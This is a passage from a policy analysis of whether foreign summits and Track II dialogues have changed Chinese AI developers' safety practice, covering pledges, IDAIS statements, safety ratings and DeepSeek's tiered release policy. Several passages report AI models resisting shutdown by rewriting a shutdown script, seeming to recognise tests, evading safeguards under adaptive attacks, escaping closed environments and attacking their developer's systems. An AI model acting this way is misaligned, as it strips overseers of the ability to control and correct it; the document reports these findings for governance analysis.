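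CAICT did more to follow up its own pledge. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams, test data and other measures by 15 March 2025, to collect good examples for the industry. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly disclosed how they were carrying out their promises. Such disclosures put companies on the fourth step of the scale if outsiders can compare them with real products, but the companies write the disclosures themselves. It is unclear whether the alliance has ever found that a signatory broke the pledge.

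On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised version of the pledge at a conference in Shanghai, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the foreign guests. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) issued the text in Chinese and English as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The main addition was a seventh commitment, to international cooperation. The sixth now covers the misuse of advanced AI in high-risk situations, which brings it closer to the concerns of the Seoul summit.

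The 2025 revision also removed the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. It still has no thresholds, 14 months after Seoul, so if the Chinese drafters were gradually moving towards the Seoul text, they had not yet adopted its central promise.

AI Frontiers treats the revision as a second round of commitments and notes that DeepSeek and some other important companies were absent from it. DeepSeek's absence may not mean it had lost interest. CnAISDA's members launched the revision, and the association's founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, with no commercial developers. CnAISDA published no list of company signatories with the revision, and CAICT said it would next work with the companies that had signed, through disclosure and testing.

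There is little sign that the original group has grown. The 2024 document called the 17 companies the "first" to sign, which suggests the alliance expected more, but the International AI Safety Report still counted 17 in February 2026. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the industry a general framework for safety action, and its preface does not mention the pledge or how well companies have kept it.

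CAICT has also worked with at least one British organisation outside the summits. In July 2025, it launched a safety initiative for open-source models with a UN agency, the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and others, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). The Chinese pledge had a clause on open-source safety and the Seoul text did not, so the British body was joining work on a Chinese priority.

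The new commitment to international cooperation may also help explain the change in Singapore. Under it, companies should take part in global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about managing risks. Ten months later, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant and Huawei, which had all signed the original pledge, sent people to the second Singapore meeting, as did CAICT. They may have had other reasons to go, but a Chinese institution had by then begun to expect responsible companies to attend such meetings.

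## Unofficial dialogues and the support of Canada and Korea

At a private IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, more than a year before Singapore's first meeting, the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance joined Western scientists in signing a statement on what AI systems should never do. Unofficial dialogues have therefore reached more senior people at Chinese developers than the Singapore meetings are known to have. It is less clear that the companies acted differently afterwards, or that Britain, Canada and South Korea deserve much of the credit.

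### How a Track II meeting is supposed to work

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a manual for organisers of such meetings. It came out on 31 October 2023, the day of the first IDAIS meeting, and Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs IDAIS. The manual is therefore a good guide to what IDAIS's organisers hoped to achieve.

Participants speak for themselves, and most have technical training in AI. Under the Chatham House Rule, they may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They look for points they can agree on, such as how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, and avoid anything like a negotiation. They may then publish a joint statement. Afterwards they try to persuade their governments and employers.

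The joint statement is meant to address Guest and colleagues' worry that American and Chinese developers will both skip safety measures because each expects the other to. Suppose two rival companies are each considering a long safety test before a release. Compared with skipping the test, a company that runs it ends up $20 million better off if its rival runs it too and $50 million worse off if the rival doesn't. Each company should therefore run the test only if it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to do so. A statement by professors might raise that estimate from 40% to 50%, which is still too low to justify the test. A promise from the rival's chief executive might raise it to 80%, which is high enough, so it matters a good deal who signs.

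The process can fail well before that point if companies stay away for fear that their staff will reveal technical secrets. Guest and colleagues suggest focusing on conceptual questions and setting guidelines against sharing technical details, but engineers who hear only about concepts have less to take back to their teams.

Participants may also have less influence at home than their foreign colleagues assume. The manual advises organisers to make those limits clear, so that people don't lose trust in a participant whose own institution ignores what he said. According to the manual, Chinese participants will probably have closer government ties than Americans on average, which should help them pass on advice but may restrict what they can say. Officials in either country might see the meeting as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy, in which case safety-minded experts who attended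 could lose some of the influence they already had.

Guest and colleagues see a modest use for middle powers. People from third countries make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China, and Singapore and Switzerland are fairly neutral places to hold one.

### The five IDAIS meetings

| Date | Place | Main subject | Signatories from Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
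| 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Joint research and policy on severe risks | None |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines for AI development | Peng Zhang, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | AI safety as a global public good | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception by AI systems | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Tian Tian of RealAI |
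| 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not established |

The names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS. StepFun is a start-up that builds large models, and RealAI is the security company that also sent someone to Singapore in 2026. The text of Tsinghua's two accounts of the London meeting names only the four founders of IDAIS, all academics, so it is unclear whether anyone from a commercial developer signed.

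Nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. The company people who signed were senior, and five of their six signatures came from the two meetings in China. A chief executive can more easily spare one day for a meeting in Beijing than four days for one in Venice. A group that the World Internet Conference convened in China shows a similar pattern. Its report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, lists two writers each from Tencent and MiniMax alongside academics from Southampton and Munich, but Tencent appears on neither of the Singapore lists.

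These numbers are small, and organisers may invite more local people wherever they go. But they are some evidence against the argument that companies need neutral ground. A host who wants to meet the heads of Chinese AI companies may do better to find a Chinese partner and travel to China, as the Safe AI Forum did in 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab.

IDAIS also gave foreign scientists access to senior Chinese officials and chief executives who did not sign the red lines. The scientists presented the red lines to them on the second day in Beijing. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

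Zhipu is the best evidence that these dialogues can influence a company. The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Two months after its chief executive signed the statement, Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. However, ByteDance did not sign in Seoul, although its head of research had signed the Beijing statement. This may be because a head of research, unlike a chief executive, usually can't commit a company, or because Zhipu was keener from the start.

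Later evidence suggests that Zhipu's leaders sign such texts readily. In October 2025 Peng Zhang signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight companies, and he was the only corporate leader among them to have signed. Nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. Yet by June 2026 Zhipu had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

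IDAIS may have had more effect on Singapore. Ong Chen Hui of IMDA, the agency behind the Singapore Exchange, signed the Venice statement seven months before the first Exchange. Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Tian Tian and CAICT's Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025 and were in Singapore ten months later. The private dialogue may therefore have helped bring Chinese industry to the official one, in addition to whatever Concordia AI and CAICT did.

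### What the scientists ask for

The first IDAIS statement asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Anyone with access to a company's accounts could check whether it did so. No Chinese company had a signatory at that meeting.

The London statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full in Chinese and English, addresses governments more than companies. It predicts that within a year, people outside government with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. It calls on governments to protect power grids and hospitals, and on the leading AI countries to learn to test models for themselves.

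It also asks governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, which would cost companies money. The scientists want this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and they say delays matter most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. The Chinese industry pledge has no comparable provision.

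A less demanding request is for companies to remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data of open-weight models. Retraining can undo a finished model's refusals, but a model trained without this material never learns it properly, so an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. The London statement calls this filtering useful for slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge, though not a lasting solution on its own. A Chinese developer could filter its data and still release its next model on time, so this request has a better chance of being accepted than the request for delays.

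Some Track II demands are easy for AI companies to accept because another industry would have to meet them. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and of the customers who place them, among other measures. NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, published the statement in February 2026. The London scientists asked for mandatory screening two months later. Agreement between two separate dialogues suggests that well-connected Chinese experts find the idea acceptable. But the duty would fall mainly on firms that make DNA, and no AI company signed the February statement.

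### Who paid, and what Canada and South Korea contributed

At least some of the money for IDAIS came from the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Safe AI Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from AI companies, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This follows the advice in Guest and colleagues' manual to find funders neither side will consider partisan.

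Two of the five meetings took place in Britain. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The British government deserves some indirect credit for the 2023 meeting, which took place the day before the government's Bletchley summit and aimed to inform it. But the British venues are weak evidence of British policy, because a university and a learned society are not the government.

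Little is documented about Canadian or South Korean support for these dialogues. None of these accounts of IDAIS and its funding mentions money from either government, though both governments may have funded other work with Chinese experts. No signatory of the first four statements is listed as working for a Canadian or South Korean government body.

Canada did supply scientists. Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. They make Canada more prominent in these dialogues than South Korea, but they work for universities, and neither they nor Mila, Bengio's research institute, speak for the Canadian government.

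The two governments' own documented roles are more limited:

- Each has a nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list Mona Nemer for Canada and Kyoung Mu Lee for South Korea, on the same panel as China's Yi Zeng.
- South Korea's AI safety institute took part in the second Singapore meeting. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names its representative, Kim Myuhng Joo, among the contributors.
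- South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where Zhipu signed.

The Seoul summit is the only event hosted by Canada or South Korea at which a Chinese company made a promise. Both countries have seats on the Report's panel, which put them in contact with one Chinese academic. Kim could have met Alibaba's or Huawei's representative in Singapore, but Singapore had arranged that meeting.

Canada may have influenced China through the design of its AI safety institute rather than through dialogues. It built the institute as a network of existing organisations, unlike Britain and the United States, which each set up a new body. France and India also used networks, and China then chose a similar design for its own AI safety association.

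### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, the former officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, discuss how the dialogue has been useful.

They make modest claims for the dialogue. Edelman says it lets experts explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away from the results. Officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions of every problem, so outsiders can do some of their thinking for them. The Americans learned that their Chinese counterparts share their fear of terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass describes progress as "very jagged": some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and others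 achieved a lot.

Neither man names a policy that exists because of the dialogue, although both have an interest in defending it. One possible example is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Even if the dialogue helped bring that about, the agreement covers armed forces and places no requirements on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

More practically, unofficial dialogues may help officials prepare for official ones. Hass calls the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of its purpose. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the official dialogue that began in September 2026. Experts who have argued over the same subjects for years could help officials avoid repeating the earlier mistake there.

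Edelman also points out that the Cold War model fits AI badly because private companies invented most of the technology, with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. The Soviet government owned the missiles that its physicists convinced it to limit, but Alibaba owns its AI models, so a Tsinghua professor who convinces Beijing that open-weight models are risky has not yet convinced the company that owns them.

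The dialogue has also lasted seven years with an American and a Chinese institution in charge, so middle powers are evidently not essential to Track II, though they may be useful.

### China's AI safety association and the route through advisers

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a good test of whether foreign meetings can influence companies through Chinese advisers. Singer and colleagues trace it partly to the Bletchley invitation, which they think helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in Beijing. They are frank about how little the association can do, even though one of them, Guest, also co-wrote the manual on dialogues and so had reason to hope that dialogues work.

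China showed no immediate sign after Bletchley that it would found an institute. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference responded to Max Tegmark, who was on their panel, with enthusiasm for the idea. After the party leadership called for AI safety supervision that July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to present themselves as the natural home for an institute. In September, the Venice meeting of IDAIS held sessions on AI safety institutes and "early warning thresholds". Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng all signed its statement. Five months later, institutes led by Yao and Xue hosted the Paris event where CnAISDA debuted, and Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became its public champion.

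The resulting body, CnAISDA, was mainly for talking to foreigners. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab did. Its design gave it no power to make a company act on a bad test result.

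Proposals can weaken on their way to companies, as the idea of thresholds did. The English version of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Venice session of IDAIS used the same wording and involved several of the same people, so IDAIS is a likely source. The Chinese version keeps the reference to red lines but calls only for early warning of such systems, without thresholds. The advisers had got the idea into an international document, but the revised industry commitments that CnAISDA issued in July 2025 do not include thresholds, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not required to set them.

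Advisers do not always agree with their foreign colleagues. Bengio has warned that publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to disaster. Fu signed IDAIS statements alongside him, but in an article about CnAISDA's launch she argued that open models have a safety advantage because outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her view also suits Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights. A foreign host could not rely on her to argue in China for withholding them.

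Official language has moved further since then. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI that called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi gave a similar list in Shanghai in July 2026 and also spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, includes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of encouraging statements.

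DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists, identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It also casts doubt on whether he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by the term. A party journal had just discussed human control in a broader sense that included preserving people's judgement and power. A leader can support that without supporting tests of whether a model would resist being switched off.

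The standards committee TC260 was more specific in September 2026, when its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models. According to MIRI, the framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of closed environments. The IDAIS scientists had warned of much the same behaviour in Shanghai 14 months earlier, in a statement that two CAICT officials signed. But American developers had already published many of these findings, so the committee's drafters could have read them without any dialogue.

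The previous version of the framework was voluntary guidance. MIRI's collection, last updated in October 2026, contains no Chinese rule that requires a developer to delay a dangerous model, although MIRI was gathering statements rather than searching for laws.

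## Whether the companies' safety practice has changed

Within seven months of the second Singapore meeting, two leading Chinese developers had clearly changed their safety practice, and neither was on the meeting's list of contributors. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training data of its newest model. In December DeepSeek published a policy of not releasing any model it judges too dangerous. These changes belong on the top two steps of the scale, which are publishing a procedure or test result and changing a decision about training or release. The companies that did go to Singapore have shown less change, although some disclose so little that it is hard to be sure.

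### What the independent ratings found

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3 (D-), Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (D-) and DeepSeek 0.47 (F). Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+). All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment category, which covers the tests a company has run, not its promises. France's Mistral also failed that category, and the American company xAI scored lower overall than Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, so poor marks are not limited to Chinese companies.

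The Chinese companies' grades had not improved since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell, and the institute had added two indicators, so stricter marking may explain part of the decline. Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D-, but the reviewers attributed its rating largely to Chinese regulation, since it had no published framework. The evidence also ends 15 days after the Singapore meeting, which is too soon to show any effect of the meeting.

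China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a broader count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result at or before launch.

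The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. A developer that releases a flagship model and 20 smaller versions, but publishes results only for the flagship, scores under 5% even though it has reported on the version most likely to be dangerous. Many of the early models were also probably too weak to do serious harm. Having only nine results at launch is harder to excuse, because nine companies must have released far more than nine flagships in almost six years.

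### What each company had published by December 2026

Only the first four companies in the table had someone at the Singapore meeting in May 2026. "Not checked" marks companies that neither rating covered. "Not established" means the evidence is inconclusive, so the company may have done more than the table shows.

| Company | Frontier safety framework | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing | Release or feature restricted |
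|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Some disclosure on misaligned behaviour; F for risk assessment | CAICT, November 2025 | Companion feature, July 2026; other restrictions reported in December, without details |
| ByteDance | Not established | Not established | Not established | Companion feature, July 2026 |
| Ant Group | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
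| Huawei | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Tencent | Not established | Not established | Not established | Companion feature, July 2026; other restrictions reported in December, without details |
| DeepSeek | Summary published 3 December 2026 | Commissioned results published November 2026 | CAICT, November 2025; CAISI, April 2026; Concordia AI, November 2026 | None known |
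| Moonshot | Not established | Not established | Concordia AI, as a comparison, November 2026 | Hacking ability reduced before release; announced October 2026 |
| Zhipu | None by June 2026 | Tests described in a survey; F for risk assessment | CAICT, November 2025; CAISI, 2026; Concordia AI, as a comparison, November 2026 | None known |

Outside testing reveals little about a company's own practice unless the company asked for it, because anyone can download open weights and test them, whether or not the developer cares about the result. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*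 reports that the American testing centre CAISI examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

The evaluation that Concordia AI published in November is different because DeepSeek commissioned it.

### DeepSeek's policy and its outside test

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The published summary runs to 12 pages. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company will place each unreleased model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk:

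- **L1:** The model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek may release the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight models but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a red line, prefer safeguards that still work after release, and consider releasing it in stages.
- **L3:** The model is at or above the frontier. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its written analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

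DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any open release in the top two tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, though they may invite outside experts. Before openly releasing any model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that run on the company's servers, because people who download the weights do not get those filters (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

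This is close to what companies promised in Seoul and goes well beyond the Chinese industry pledge. Of the two texts, DeepSeek signed only the Chinese pledge.

The tiers have a weakness, because they compare a model with its rivals. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the frontier model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases open weights that score 75, the same DeepSeek model drops into L1, although it can do as much damage as before. A reasonable argument for this is that a model adds little danger when a stronger one is already free to download. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Only the red lines in the upper tiers could stop that, and it is unclear how DeepSeek will measure how close a model is to them.

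DeepSeek's August model would probably have passed easily. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, which would put it in L1 in every area. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests.

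The model's safeguards were a bigger worry. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers tried to get around the safeguards and adapted their methods as they went. In tests that gave the model a chance to avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so these shutdown figures may not reflect how it behaves when it doesn't.

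DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change or veto the findings, so the assessment deserves more trust than a company's own report. But Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's online interface, so it could not assess what an attacker could do by retraining the weights. The results also came out 15 weeks after the date in the model's name, too late for the public to use them in judging the release.

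### Models and features that companies held back

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. The company told reporters that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It still planned to publish the weights by 4 November. This is a fifth-step change, because Moonshot altered how it trained a model and gave up some ability that paying security firms might have wanted. An outside test would be needed to establish how much ability it gave up.

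MiniMax, which is not among the eight companies in the table, went further in December. It withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to a small group of approved Chinese research institutions. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax's tests showed M4 could break published cryptographic schemes, escape from closed test environments and attack the company's own infrastructure. Ma was writing for the Global Times, a state newspaper that wanted to show Chinese companies as responsible, and describing a model as dangerous also advertises its capabilities, but MiniMax did restrict the product. Ma also mentions new safety restrictions at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot but does not say what they are.

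The companies at Singapore made their clearest change in response to new Chinese rules on humanlike AI rather than to the dialogue. *Are we human?* (Wency Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew features that let users create AI companions in July 2026. Tencent issued a similar notice for Yuanbao, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The rules came into force on 15 July, the day ByteDance's Doubao chatbot was due to lose the feature. ByteDance directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, so it moved part of the service instead of ending it. The rules concern emotional dependence, not the catastrophic risks that foreign hosts usually want to discuss.

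### Companies at the meetings and companies outside them

Four of the eight companies were in Singapore, and none of them has announced a change aimed at severe risks since May 2026, while two of the other four, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have. Including the vague December reports would raise the counts to one attendee (Alibaba) and three non-attendees (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent). If hosting influenced companies directly, we would expect the opposite, with attendees changing more, or sooner, than non-attendees.

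This is weak evidence that attendance makes no difference, and no evidence that it does harm. If two of the eight companies had changed at random, there would be about a 21% chance that both were among the four that did not attend. Neither rating covered Ant or Huawei, so either company may have made a change that went unnoticed. Seven months is also a short time for a large company to turn a conference discussion into a new release process.

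The companies also differed before they attended the dialogues. Moonshot and DeepSeek depend on their models for their business and publish the weights of their best ones, so they had to decide early what to do about a model that could help hackers. Ant and Huawei may not have had to make that decision. A fairer comparison would match companies with equally capable models and similar release policies, but there are too few Chinese developers to do this.

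The companies' safety practice only partly matches their earlier contact with middle powers. In June 2026, Zhipu and Alibaba scored above DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's ratings. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and reviewed the first International AI Safety Report, and Alibaba had attended meetings at Bletchley and in Singapore. Zhipu was also the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and the institute. Companies that have more contact with foreigners may therefore be more willing to answer their questions. By December, though, DeepSeek had published the kind of framework that Zhipu had promised.

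Among commercial developers, MiniMax provides the strongest evidence that the hosts have influenced safety practice. It joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, and 22 months later it held back part of a model on safety grounds, which is roughly what signatories promised to do. But it had not published the framework that the commitments required as a first step, so it is doubtful that they were guiding its decisions.

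Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that took part in both Singapore meetings, acted sooner than any of the companies. In July 2025, three months after the first meeting, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published test results, and AI Frontiers notes that it ran the tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is a concrete British influence on Chinese safety testing, although a laboratory can use such software without attending meetings.

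The comparison is also flawed because ideas from Singapore could have reached companies that weren't there. Concordia AI supplied one of the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and published its test of DeepSeek six months after the Singapore meeting. If its staff applied lessons from writing the Consensus to the test, DeepSeek was not really outside the dialogue.

### The founder who signed the call for red lines

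Tang Jie's signature on the Global Call for AI Red Lines allows a closer comparison between what a company's leader supports and what the company does. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists him among the first people to sign, as the founder of Z.ai, Zhipu's current name. The call, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviour of AI. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed as individuals, but a founder has far more say over his company than an engineer.

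Nine months later, Zhipu had published no red line of its own. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave it an F for risk assessment and another for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Zhipu released the weights of its powerful GLM-5.2 model in the same month that evidence collection for those grades ended.

Tang could answer that there is no contradiction, because the call is for governments to set the limits. If Zhipu alone held back a model, its users could switch to Qwen or Kimi the same day, whereas an international rule would also bind its rivals. On this view, a founder may sincerely want a limit but have good reason not to adopt it alone. The institute's reviewers objected to this attitude in Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity".

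The answer explains why Zhipu would avoid expensive steps such as withholding a model, but not why it neglected to publish a framework or a policy to protect whistleblowers. Publishing either would have lost it few customers, yet the reviewers found neither. Tang's signature is therefore good evidence of what he thinks governments should do, but not of how Zhipu behaves. Hosts who collect signatures from executives should expect the same gap between what executives sign and what their companies do, unless they ask for something a company can do alone and outsiders can check.

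### Why the companies changed

Dates can rule out some explanations for the changes.

| Change | What came before it | Explanation the dates favour |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent act on companion features, July 2026 | Beijing unveiled the rules in April and set them to apply from 15 July | Chinese rules |
| Moonshot announces a cut in hacking ability, 24 October 2026 | New national safety guidance in September; draft export controls about a week earlier | A decision that predates the draft controls |
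| DeepSeek publishes its policy, 3 December 2026 | The September guidance; Concordia AI's test; announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic from 18 November | Existing foreign frameworks, with growing official concern at home |
| MiniMax restricts M4, December 2026 | Draft export controls; MiniMax's own tests | Chinese rules, its engineers' findings, or both |

Chinese rules explain the companion features. Three rivals acted within days of each other, just before a legal deadline, whether or not they had been to Singapore. We would expect this pattern from the state route.

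The rules explain Moonshot's behavior less fully. The draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says they would not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or app, so their main target is technology that leaves the country, such as published weights. Removing hacking skills from an open-weight model is a sensible response. But Moonshot could not have removed data from the training of a model with about three trillion parameters in the week after the draft appeared, so either officials had warned it earlier or it had its own reasons.

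By July, China's commerce ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Those talks make it harder to test whether hosting dialogues influences the companies. If Alibaba withholds its next model's weights, outsiders could not tell whether it did so to protect the public from misuse or to keep Chinese technology from foreigners. MiniMax's decision to offer M4's restricted abilities only to institutions in China is already ambiguous in this way.

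DeepSeek's policy also followed a series of official signals. Xi Jinping spoke about preventing loss of control on 17 July, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out in September with an appendix on grading AI risks and a warning about AI that improves itself. Its preface mentions companies among the bodies that helped to prepare it, so companies may have influenced the state too. No known rule required DeepSeek to publish one, and the company had completed the state's registration for open release by 22 October, six weeks before publishing the policy. The state's own testing plans also had a different emphasis. Richard Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the national benchmark would deal with problems such as data leaks and false answers.

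Two American statements came too late to have prompted DeepSeek's work on its policy, though they may have affected when it was published. On 18 November OpenAI described pausing some internal training to meet its safety standards, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. 刘 sets DeepSeek's policy beside both, but DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside assessment that was finished by 26 November. Older American frameworks, which grade capabilities and set conditions for release, are a likelier source for the policy's content. So is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which uses almost the same four categories and also calls them systemic risks.

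American models may have influenced Moonshot more than American policies did. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, which showed every developer what the next generation of models might do. By September, Anthropic researchers' warnings about losing control of AI had also drawn attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

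There is little sign that customers or stock exchanges forced any of these changes. Chinese companies published safety results at launch for only nine of 857 models, and they would have published more if buyers had insisted on them. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Five months later Zhipu still had no framework, while DeepSeek, which is privately held, went on to publish one. Some large customers may have asked for assurances in private contracts.

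The companies' own researchers probably mattered more than the public evidence can show. MiniMax's engineers strengthened the company's defences after watching M4 attack its systems, and such an attack is a good reason to restrict a model even without advice from Beijing or Singapore. At Moonshot, somebody had to propose giving up a useful skill months before the launch. Neither company has published its internal discussions, so the researchers may have been acting on their own worries, foreign papers or a hint from an official.

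The hosts' strongest claim to influence concerns a small part of DeepSeek's policy. Both the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report advised developers to test open-weight models for misuse before release, and DeepSeek has now promised to run such tests without its usual filters. Concordia AI could have passed that advice from Singapore to DeepSeek, but it already had the expertise DeepSeek needed before the second Singapore meeting. It had published a risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025 and was running its own platform for monitoring frontier models by the end of that year.

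## Other ways to influence Chinese developers, and who needs a host

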